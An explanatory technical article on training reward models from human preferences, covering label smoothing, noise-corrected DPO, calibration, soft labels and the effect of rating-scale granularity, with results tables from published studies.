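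Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that hidden context preserves the ranking of responses by average utility if it adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Ordinary lapses of attention might meet this condition. Family income doesn't, because it changes the value of the grant answer far more than the value of a list of deadlines.

The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which instructions the rater was following. They gave three such models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

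| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise between two standards that each make sense alone. The labels would conflict even if raters followed their instructions perfectly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response. Binary labels can help such a model distinguish divisive responses from mediocre ones, because a divisive response wins and loses unpredictably across many comparisons, while a mediocre one reliably beats bad responses and loses to good ones. In one version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. This drop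 made the missing context detectable even though nobody had recorded it.

When each response was judged by the average of its distribution, both versions preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Judging by the bottom end of the distribution instead reduced those rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was then about two points lower than the standard model's.

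### How well calibrated reward models are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies this measure to reward models and counts each comparison in both directions, so that a 70% prediction for A is also a 30% prediction for B.

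If half the pairs are like P and half are like Q, A wins 77.5% of the time. A model with a gap of 2 for every pair predicts 88%, so its calibration error is 10.6 percentage points. A model that predicts 77.5% for every pair has a calibration error of zero, so calibration error detects inflated gaps but can miss a complete failure to tell P from Q.

Zhang and colleagues' figures for MultiPref fit that description. The model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 76.2% but agreed with only 66.3% of individual votes. The model trained on every vote had an average confidence of 64.7% and agreed with 64.8% of them. Keeping the minority votes removed the overconfidence almost entirely, but the same model couldn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

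*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compares the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and one is correct. Thies and colleagues converted each model's scores into probabilities that each answer was the best, and compared these with how often such answers were in fact the best. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poor guide in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

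This tests calibration against correct answers, not against human votes. If A were the correct answer in every pair like P and Q, a model that reproduced the vote shares perfectly would have a calibration error of 22.5 points, because it would be too unsure of the right answer. *InfAlign* uses "calibration" in another sense, for a match between a response's score and its rank among 100 responses to the same prompt. On most of the ten prompts it examined, the score and rank didn't match.

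*RewardUQ* compared several ways of adding uncertainty estimates to reward models and found that the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models and would probably have done better with models already tuned for reward modeling.

A more direct remedy is to train on the whole distribution of preferences on a question instead of a single label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with language models that act as judges. The best results came from a reward based on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that uses squared error. A logarithmic reward did worse, possibly because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that training becomes unstable. With the Brier reward, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B reached a mean squared error of 0.0764, far lower than without tuning. That is still a typical error of about 28 percentage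 points, not much less than the 35-point gap between P and Q.

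## What label smoothing restores and what it invents

To find out how people split on a pair, a developer has to pay for several votes on it. Label smoothing needs no extra votes. It replaces every hard target with a slightly less certain one, such as 0.9 for 1, and makes the same change to every example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for image classifiers. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, give the formula for K classes:

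target for class k = (1 − α) × yₖ + α/K

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and α sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

A comparison has only two classes, "A wins" and "B wins", so it is simpler to write ε for the loser's target and 1 − ε for the winner's. A winner's target of 0.9 then means ε = 0.1, or α = 0.2 in the formula above. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divides α among the wrong classes only, so α = ε for comparisons.

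### One target for every pair

With smoothing, the loss for the label "A wins" is

loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(g) − ε ln σ(−g)

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap g is σ(g) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest at g = ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, this gap is 2.20.

Suppose pairs P and Q each have one memorized label, "A wins". With label smoothing, both gaps settle at 2.20, but the correct gap is 0.41 for P and 2.94 for Q. P's gap is therefore more than five times its correct size, and Q's is a quarter too small. Changing ε moves both gaps together, so no value of ε makes both correct.

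Smoothing restores the effect of the KL penalty, which disappears when a gap is infinite. With a gap of 2.20 and β = 5, the ideal model writes A 61% of the time if it started from even odds. But smoothing limits the model only weakly at common settings. In DPO with β = 0.1, a gap of 2.20 lets training multiply the odds of A over B by about 3.5 billion, whereas IPO stops at 148. The smoothed target would have to be as low as 0.62 to match IPO's limit.

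If the data include every vote, the votes already average to the right target, so smoothing makes the target less accurate. When a share p of the labels favors A, the average smoothed target is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Smoothing lowers the target for P from 60% to 58% and for Q from 95% to 86%, and the gaps shrink to 0.32 and 1.82.

### A guard against overconfidence

Software documentation gives two reasons for smoothing preference labels. EasyDeL, a library for training models, describes it as a way to prevent overconfidence. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page describes the same setting as uncertainty about the labels. The first reason requires only that models trained on hard targets tend to be overconfident. The second is a claim about how the labels came to be wrong.

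There is good evidence for the first. Müller and colleagues measured expected calibration error with and without label smoothing, and with temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. The table shows the errors in percentage points.

| Task | Hard targets | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 100 classes | 15.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
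| ImageNet photographs | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| English–German translation | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Temperature scaling did slightly better each time, although it uses a single constant, which can't contain information about individual examples. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that smoothing has recovered such information.

In the translation task, smoothing also made the cross-entropy worse, and no temperature setting eliminated the difference. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the smoothed model's probabilities were further from the true ones overall, even though they were better calibrated. The translations were still slightly better.

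More recent work applies smoothing during instruction tuning, when language models learn to follow instructions from example answers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same problem in every language tested. Using smoothing with α = 0.1, Huang and colleagues reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 5.0 to 1.2 points. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%.

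The targets here are tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. One of the models, Gemma 2 2B, has about 256,000 of them, and smoothing spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over them all, including those that would make no sense in the sentence. No rater or writer supplied that distribution. Smoothing penalizes extreme scores, and it stops working when a model doesn't tend to produce them. It helped the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 much less than the 8B version. Huang and colleagues attribute this to combining a large vocabulary with a small internal representation, which limits how confident a model can become.

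### Labels flipped at a known rate

The second reason for smoothing treats some labels as mistakes. Suppose the true verdicts favor A with probability p, and a random fraction ε of the records then have winner and loser swapped. The recorded share for A is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.1, q is 58% for P and 86% for Q. The formula for q is the same as for smoothing, so flipping 10% of the labels shrinks the gaps by the same amount as smoothing them with ε = 0.1.

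Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the chance that a record reads "A wins" when the reward gap is g, which is (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g). The exact loss for such a record is the negative logarithm of this sum. The logarithm of a weighted average is never less than the weighted average of the logarithms, so

−ln[(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)] ≤ −(1 − ε) ln σ(g) − ε ln σ(−g)

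The right-hand side is the smoothed loss. Replacing g with DPO's implied reward gap gives conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. Conservative DPO thus minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss, and the two losses have different minima. Given enough votes, the exact loss is lowest when σ(g) equals the true share p. The smoothed loss shrinks a share that the flips have already shrunk, so Q falls from 95% to 86% with the flips and then to 79% with smoothing.

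Chowdhury and colleagues correct for the flips by subtracting where smoothing adds. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss if A is the winner and L(B) for the loss if B is. For a record that reads "A wins", their loss is

loss = [(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true verdict is "A wins" and the record is wrong with probability ε. When we average over right and wrong records, the L(B) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(A) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average is therefore L(A), the ordinary loss on the true label.

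For ε = 0.1, this correction amounts to training on targets of 1.125 for "A wins" and −0.125 for "B wins". These are more extreme than hard targets, so the correction moves labels in the opposite direction from smoothing. The table shows the best gap under each loss when 10% of the records are flipped.

| Loss | P, many votes | Q, many votes | One memorized label, "A wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 1.82 | no limit |
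| Smoothed | 0.26 | 1.31 | 2.20 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.41 | 2.94 | no limit |
| True gap | 0.41 | 2.94 | |

Smoothing preserves the direction of the majority's preference as long as ε is below one half. It gets the size of that preference right only for an evenly split pair or, with one memorized label, for a pair with 90% support. The corrected loss recovers both direction and size if ε is right and the model sees enough similar pairs. On a memorized label, however, the corrected loss causes more of the overconfidence that smoothing is supposed to prevent than the ordinary loss does, because its upward pull on the gap never falls below 0.125.

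The two losses are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one setting, label_smoothing, that controls both. Setting it to 0.1 gives a target of 0.9 under conservative DPO and 1.125 under the corrected loss.

### When the flip rate is a guess

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate, ε, is known, and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2. If the developer overestimates the rate, setting ε to 0.1 when the records contain no errors, Q's average target becomes (0.95 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.06. No finite gap can match a probability above 1, so Q's gap grows without limit even though the data contain every vote.

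A developer can't determine the error rate from votes alone, because an 86% share could mean 95% support with one label in ten flipped or 86% support with no errors. Most of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues examined came from differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. If a developer treated all of P's dissenting votes as errors and set ε to 0.4, the corrected share would be (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 100%, which would make a contested pair appear unanimous.

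Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss under conditions that matched its assumptions. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, on 10,000 comparisons to write positive movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, flipped 40% of the remaining labels and gave the methods the flip rate. The table shows the average reward of the resulting reviews. Ordinary training on clean labels gave an average reward of 0.99.

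| Training method | Ordinary loss | Smoothed | Noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best both times. Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model. With this many flips, smoothing leaves very little signal. A pair that everyone agrees on has a recorded share of 60%, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers it to 52%, which reduces the best gap from 0.41 to 0.08. That may explain the DPO result, but not why the same loss improved the reward model.

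On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, the differences were smaller. Training Llama 2 7B improved its win rate by 45.8% with ordinary DPO, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for the corrected loss, then used the same value for smoothing, which favors their method.

The correction also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much for a flip rate of 10% and 25 times for 40%. The symmetric losses that Nishimori and colleagues tested don't require a known flip rate, but they don't preserve the size of the gaps.

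Newer methods no longer assume that every label is equally reliable. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, using how far training has shifted the model towards each response. The tied category matters because a close call like P can look like an error. But the evidence comes partly from the model being trained, so if the model is wrong about a pair, the method may "correct" a label that was right.

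### What smoothing erases

Smoothing can also remove information that a model would otherwise learn from hard labels. Müller and colleagues looked at how image classifiers represent training pictures just before the final layer. With hard targets, pictures of poodles formed a broad cluster, and their positions reflected how much each poodle resembled a tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same target, pulled the poodles into a tight cluster at nearly equal distances from the other classes and removed most of the information about resemblance.

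The loss appeared in knowledge distillation, when models trained with label smoothing served as teachers. In a test on handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard targets and another form of regularization had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

Shen and colleagues disputed the general conclusion, arguing that the lost information mostly concerns classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and tench. Smoothing moved the cluster centers for toy and miniature poodles further apart, which should help a student distinguish them. In their experiments, smoothed teachers did not harm students, and a student's performance depended mainly on its teacher's accuracy.

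In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) traced the conflict to temperature. Distillation often divides the teacher's and student's scores by a temperature above 1, which gives more weight to the wrong classes. They found that, with a smoothed teacher, a higher temperature pushes the student's representations of similar classes back towards each other and cancels the benefit Shen and colleagues had described. They recommended a temperature of 1 for smoothed teachers. This doesn't fully account for the earlier results, since Müller and colleagues also used a temperature of 1 with smoothed teachers in one experiment and found that distillation was no better than training the student directly with smoothing.

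Three later studies indicate that distillation is more than an elaborate form of smoothing. Unlike smoothed targets, a teacher's targets vary from one example to the next. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the two methods gave similar improvements on full image datasets, but not when training data were scarce. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), smoothing matched or exceeded distillation in accuracy, but only distillation made the student's errors resemble the teacher's. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation helps language models most on tokens that are hard to predict, while a calculation suggests that smoothing should help most on easy ones.

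Comparisons have only one wrong class, so there is no resemblance between wrong classes to lose. But giving P and Q the same target erases the corresponding information, which is how clear each verdict was, in much the same way.

### Knowing when not to answer

A model that can tell clear cases from doubtful ones can refuse the doubtful ones or pass them to a person. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found that smoothing consistently made image classifiers worse at making this distinction, even when it made them more accurate. Xia, Laurent and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects and let each classifier answer only the 10% of cases on which it was most confident. Without smoothing, 1.8% of those answers were wrong, compared with 5.2% at α = 0.1 and 10.0% at α = 0.3.

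Label smoothing can move errors up a model's confidence ranking, even though it lowers the largest target without changing the order of the targets. Xia and colleagues explain this by the extra downward push that smoothing exerts on the model's top score during training. The push equals α(π − 1/K), where π is the true probability that the predicted class is correct. It is stronger for confident predictions that are right than for those that are wrong, so correct answers lose more confidence than errors do.

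For comparisons with a target of 0.9, the formula gives a push of 0.09 for Q and 0.02 for P. A model that fits both pairs well still gives Q the larger gap. But if the model has wrongly learned a large gap for P, smoothing reduces P's gap less than Q's, and P may appear to have the clearer verdict.

Xia and colleagues could undo most of the damage after training by dividing each picture's scores by a measure of their overall size. This doesn't work for a reward gap g. A comparison has only two scores, which can be written as g/2 and −g/2, and dividing them by their overall size gives the same result however large g is.

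### Soft targets measured from people

A soft target can instead come from people, and then it differs from one example to the next. For *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgments on each of 10,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. They then trained classifiers on the share of people who chose each class. These classifiers did better on unfamiliar images than those trained on hard labels, and were more robust to images altered to fool a classifier.

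The running example indicates how many votes such targets need. Suppose half the pairs are like P and half are like Q. The table shows the typical (root mean square) distance between a pair's training target and its true vote share.

| Training target | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One vote, hard target | 38 points |
| One vote, smoothed to 0.9 | 31 points |
| One vote, smoothed to 0.71 (the best choice here) | 25 points |
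| Average of five votes | 17 points |
| Average of fifty votes | 5 points |

Smoothing brings single votes closer to the truth because it reduces the error from minority votes. At the best setting, it improves them slightly more than a second vote on every pair would, but the developer can't find that setting without knowing how often people disagree. Unlike the error in unsmoothed votes, the error that remains after smoothing doesn't average out over similar pairs, so a reward model that generalizes well may do better without smoothing.

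In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) reduced the number of annotators needed per image by asking each one for probabilities. Annotators named the most likely class and gave its probability, and they could also add a second candidate and rule out impossible classes. Classifiers trained on these answers performed about as well as those trained on Peterson and colleagues' data, which used far more annotators per image, but each judgment took considerably longer.

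For language models, the closest parallel is *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trained AI judges on whole distributions of preferences. Asking individual raters for probabilities is harder to transfer to language models. A blurry image of an animal has a correct class, so an annotator's doubt is about a fact. But a rater who likes short answers may be 99% sure of preferring the short necklace answer even though 40% of people prefer the long one. To get a target of 0.6 from that rater, a developer would have to ask what share of other people would make the same choice.

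## Whether finer rating scales give better targets

Most people find it easier to grade their own preference than to guess how a crowd would vote. A rater can say that A is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than B, or grade each answer from 1 to 7. Increasing the number of available grades, called the rating granularity, takes little extra effort. Whether it improves training depends on how consistently people use the extra grades and how the loss turns them into reward gaps.

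### How many grades people can use

Since the 1920s, psychologists have disagreed about how many points a rating scale should have. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of the service at a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person used eleven scales, with between 2 and 101 points, and 129 of them repeated the exercise one to three weeks later. For each scale, the table shows how closely the two sets of ratings correlated, how well the ratings matched a separate overall rating, and how well people thought the scale let them express their feelings.

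| Grades | Correlation with own later ratings | Correlation with overall rating | Lets me express my feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

Scales with two to four grades did worst, and consistency over time peaked at around eight or nine grades. The differences in the second column are not statistically significant. People strongly disliked the two-point scale, although it measured their opinions almost as well as the others did.

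Later evidence casts doubt on the decline for scales with many grades. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave a career interest test to 3,434 Taiwanese pupils, using ten formats that ranged from five grades to a continuous line. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that doesn't come from measurement error, rose quickly up to seven or eight grades and slowly after that. For interest in practical work, it was 0.63 with five grades, 0.73 with seven, and 0.84 with both 101 grades and the line. Different classes used different formats, so some of the smaller differences in reliability may come from differences between the pupils.

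Yang and colleagues also simulated tests of different lengths. With 11 questions and 200 people, moving from three grades to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86. Keeping three grades but asking 21 questions raised it to 0.90. The statistical view predicts this, since averaging a larger number of coarse answers removes the same kind of noise as using finer ones. Longer tests also gained less from extra grades, so a preference label, which is usually a single judgment, may gain more from them than these questionnaires did.

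High reliability can mislead, however, because raters can be consistent in habits such as never using the top grade. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites evidence that such habits can account for up to a quarter of the variation in scores, and that six-point scales capture more of this variation than four-point scales. A scale may also have more grades than people can tell apart. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* found that respondents couldn't reliably distinguish some of the questionnaire's seven categories, and recommended using five or six. An older review described in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* concluded that two or three grades are too few and more than nine add little benefit, but that no single number suits every purpose.

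The range of a scale matters as well as the number of grades. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. All raters could give fractional scores, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 7 out of 10. Average human and model scores still agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale varied between tasks.

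Li and colleagues also compared each model's own scores across different scales. The scores were fairly consistent on tasks with clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less consistent on open-ended tasks, such as judging summaries. Rescaling a model's 0–10 scores to 0–5 may therefore give different targets from asking for 0–5 scores directly. Because of the fractions, the experiment is little help in determining how many grades a judge can distinguish.

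### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Grades on a finer scale can conflict with direct comparisons of the same answers, so they may not simply measure the same preference more precisely. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment for answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators graded single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs or called them equal. The researchers then inferred a preference from each pair of grades, so that an answer graded 5 counted as preferred to one graded 4. The inferred preference differed from the direct one in 58% of 500 human comparisons and in 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

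That figure overstates the conflict between formats, because it counts a tie in one and a preference in the other as a disagreement. About 80% of the grades were above 4, and if grades fell evenly and independently on 5, 6 and 7, a third of pairs would tie. People also disagree within one format. A fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called the pair equal. The conflicts between formats also tended to involve answers that annotators saw as close in quality, as one would expect of pairs like P.

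Noise may not be the only reason that grades and side-by-side choices disagree. Bansal and colleagues found cases in which people gave higher grades to denser answers but chose the more accurate answer when they saw both. In such cases the two formats measure different things, so averaging more grades would measure the preference for denser answers more precisely but not correct it.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's grades and another on its comparisons, then used each to select among several Alpaca answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference answer, the comparison-trained model improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the grade-trained model by 5.3. When people graded the answers instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. That difference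 is small, but the comparison-trained model no longer had a clear advantage.

Their grade-trained reward model also shows that a conversion can add assumptions about the distances between grades. The model fits σ(score) to grades rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is even, grades of 4, 5, 6 and 7 become 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, which correspond to scores of 0, 0.69, 1.61 and infinity. The step from 5 to 6 is then 0.92 and the step from 6 to 7 is infinite, a difference that no annotator expressed.

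### Turning "slightly better" into a loss

Grading the comparison itself avoids some of this trouble, because the rater sees both responses. But the loss still needs a number for each grade, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three common ways to supply one. In each formula below, g is the reward gap in favor of the response the rater preferred.

Meta tried adding a margin m when it trained the reward models for Llama 2:

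loss = −ln σ(g − m)

The margins were 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A larger margin requires a larger gap before the loss becomes small. The developers of HelpSteer2 multiplied the ordinary loss by a weight instead:

loss = −w ln σ(g)

The weights were 3, 2 and 1, so a strong verdict counted as much as three slight ones. A third approach assigns a probability to each grade and uses it as a soft target, which amounts to label smoothing with a different ε for each grade. The example in *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four grades.

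These losses can lead to quite different rewards. The table gives the best gap between A and B under each loss for three sets of labels. In the first, the pair has a single memorized label, "A is slightly better". In the second, 60% of raters say A is slightly better and 40% say B is slightly better, as they might for pair P. The third is the same, except that the 40% who prefer B say it is significantly better. The last row uses a threshold model, explained below, with boundaries chosen for illustration.

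| Loss | Numbers for "slightly" and "significantly" | One label | 60% slightly A, 40% slightly B | 60% slightly A, 40% significantly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | no limit | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 1 and 3 | no limit | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Scaled | 1 and 3 | no limit | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Assigned probability | 0.75 and 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Thresholds | boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.51 |

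In the last column, the methods rank the two answers differently. The ordinary and margin losses put A first, matching the majority of raters. The other three put B first because its supporters feel more strongly. That may be what a developer wants, but the result depends on numbers that no rater supplied. Under the scaled loss, B comes first only if a strong verdict counts more than 1.5 times as much as a slight one. With assigned probabilities, lowering the number for "significantly better" from 0.95 to 0.85 would put A first.

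The second column of gaps shows another effect of invented numbers. Vote shares already imply a gap of 0.41. The margin loss nearly doubles that gap, although every rater said the difference was slight. Assigned probabilities halve it, because the average target becomes 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 instead of the 0.6 that Liu and colleagues' condition requires. Smoothing shrinks a gap in the same way when the data already include the opposing votes.

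When everyone gives a pair the same grade, scaling doesn't change the gap. It only gives the pair more influence over parameters it shares with other pairs. This could be useful if the model can't fit every pair, because it would fit strong preferences ahead of slight ones. Whitfill and Slocum wanted to use willingness to pay to set the same kind of priority, but their method asks labelers for the amounts.

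Margins and weights also have some effect on memorized labels, though neither limits how large the gap can grow. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a gap grows at a rate equal to the size of the loss's gradient, and that training stops when the gap would have reached 2.9 under an ordinary loss. With the Llama 2 margins, the gap would reach 3.9 for a "slightly better" pair and 5.7 for a "significantly better" pair. With the HelpSteer2 weights, the gaps would be 2.9 and 4.1. Both methods give the stronger preference a larger gap, but the sizes of the gaps depend on when training stops.

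### Letting the data set the boundaries

*Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes learning which interval of reward gaps each grade covers. Its method borrows from ordinal regression, which statisticians use for ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe. The model assumes that a rater perceives the true reward gap plus some random variation, then reports the grade whose interval contains the result. The boundaries between intervals are called thresholds.

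HelpSteer2 has seven grades, from "B is significantly better" through a tie to "A is significantly better", so it needs six thresholds. If a grade's interval runs from a to b, its probability at a reward gap g is

P(grade) = σ(b − g) − σ(a − g)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For the thresholds in the table, "A is slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. At a gap of 1, its probability is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or 24%. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model, so if raters say "slightly better" even when answers differ a lot, that interval can widen.

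The pull of a label on the gap is σ(a − g) + σ(b − g) − 1. It is zero when g is halfway between a and b, so the gap for the single memorized label in the table settles at 1. Unlike the ordinary loss, this one can shrink an overly large gap without any opposing votes. The top grade is an exception because it has no upper boundary. Its loss is −ln σ(g − a), the margin loss with a learned margin, so a memorized "significantly better" still pulls its gap up without limit.

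The developer must also constrain the overall scale. If the model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves this, and in its training runs without a safeguard, the thresholds grew continuously. The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 10, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset.

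The method removes the invented number for each grade but keeps a logistic curve and a penalty that the developer chooses. It also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds. If one person says "significantly better" whenever another would say "slightly better", a single set of boundaries can only be a compromise between them. The thresholds also don't measure the value of an improvement, since "slightly better" gets the same interval on every question.

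### How much the learned thresholds helped

The researchers trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters, based on Llama, Mistral and Zephyr, on two datasets of human judgments, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared the three losses above with three threshold methods. The first, the symmetric method, requires "A is slightly better" to mean the same distance as "B is slightly better". The second, the asymmetric method, does not. The third adds a separate penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the gap. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better answer. The last column shows how many times out of twelve each method had the highest average.

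| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Assigned probability | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Symmetric thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Penalty for every threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

Symmetric thresholds did best on average, by about one or two percentage points. The other two threshold methods did no better than the margin and scaled losses, so learning the boundaries was not enough by itself to improve results. Results varied a good deal between models. With Llama on HelpSteer2, symmetric thresholds scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the best simpler method. With Zephyr on the same data, they tied for last at 76.8%, while assigned probabilities scored 80.7%.

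Each result comes from a single random seed. The comparison also leaves out the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so it can't show how much any of these methods gained from the grades. The models went through the data eight times, although the researchers kept the version that ranked validation pairs best. Such repetition makes it easier for a model to memorize labels, which may favor losses that stop most gaps from growing.

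A more specific test is whether the model can predict the grade. On validation pairs from HelpSteer3, the Llama version with symmetric thresholds predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. A Llama version trained on HelpSteer2 predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training pairs but only 29.7% of pairs in the HelpSteer2 test set, where it came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Random guessing among seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time. The HelpSteer2 model had learned something about strength, but much of its accuracy on the training pairs didn't carry over to new ones.

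For comparison, the researchers froze reward models trained with the three simpler losses, then fitted thresholds to their gaps. The frozen models with these thresholds predicted the exact test grade only 10.9% to 16.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn rewards and thresholds together. But they fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where gaps are probably larger than on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

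When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer an average of 3.83 points above the better one. With symmetric thresholds, the average gap was 0.50 points, or 87% smaller. The researchers take this as a sign of better calibration.

The two models may simply use different scales. The penalty on the thresholds also holds down the rewards, and nothing comparable limits the ordinary model. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error margin to 0.50 without changing any rankings. Its largest error margins were about 8 times the threshold model's (around 20, compared with below 2.5), which also fits a difference in scale. A developer could undo such a difference by adjusting β. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on scale.

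### Scrambling the grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports results with corrupted HelpSteer2 grades. In one version, the researchers moved labels one grade up or down at random, and in the other, they replaced labels with random grades. The table shows the Llama model's average RewardBench accuracy with symmetric thresholds.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
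|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

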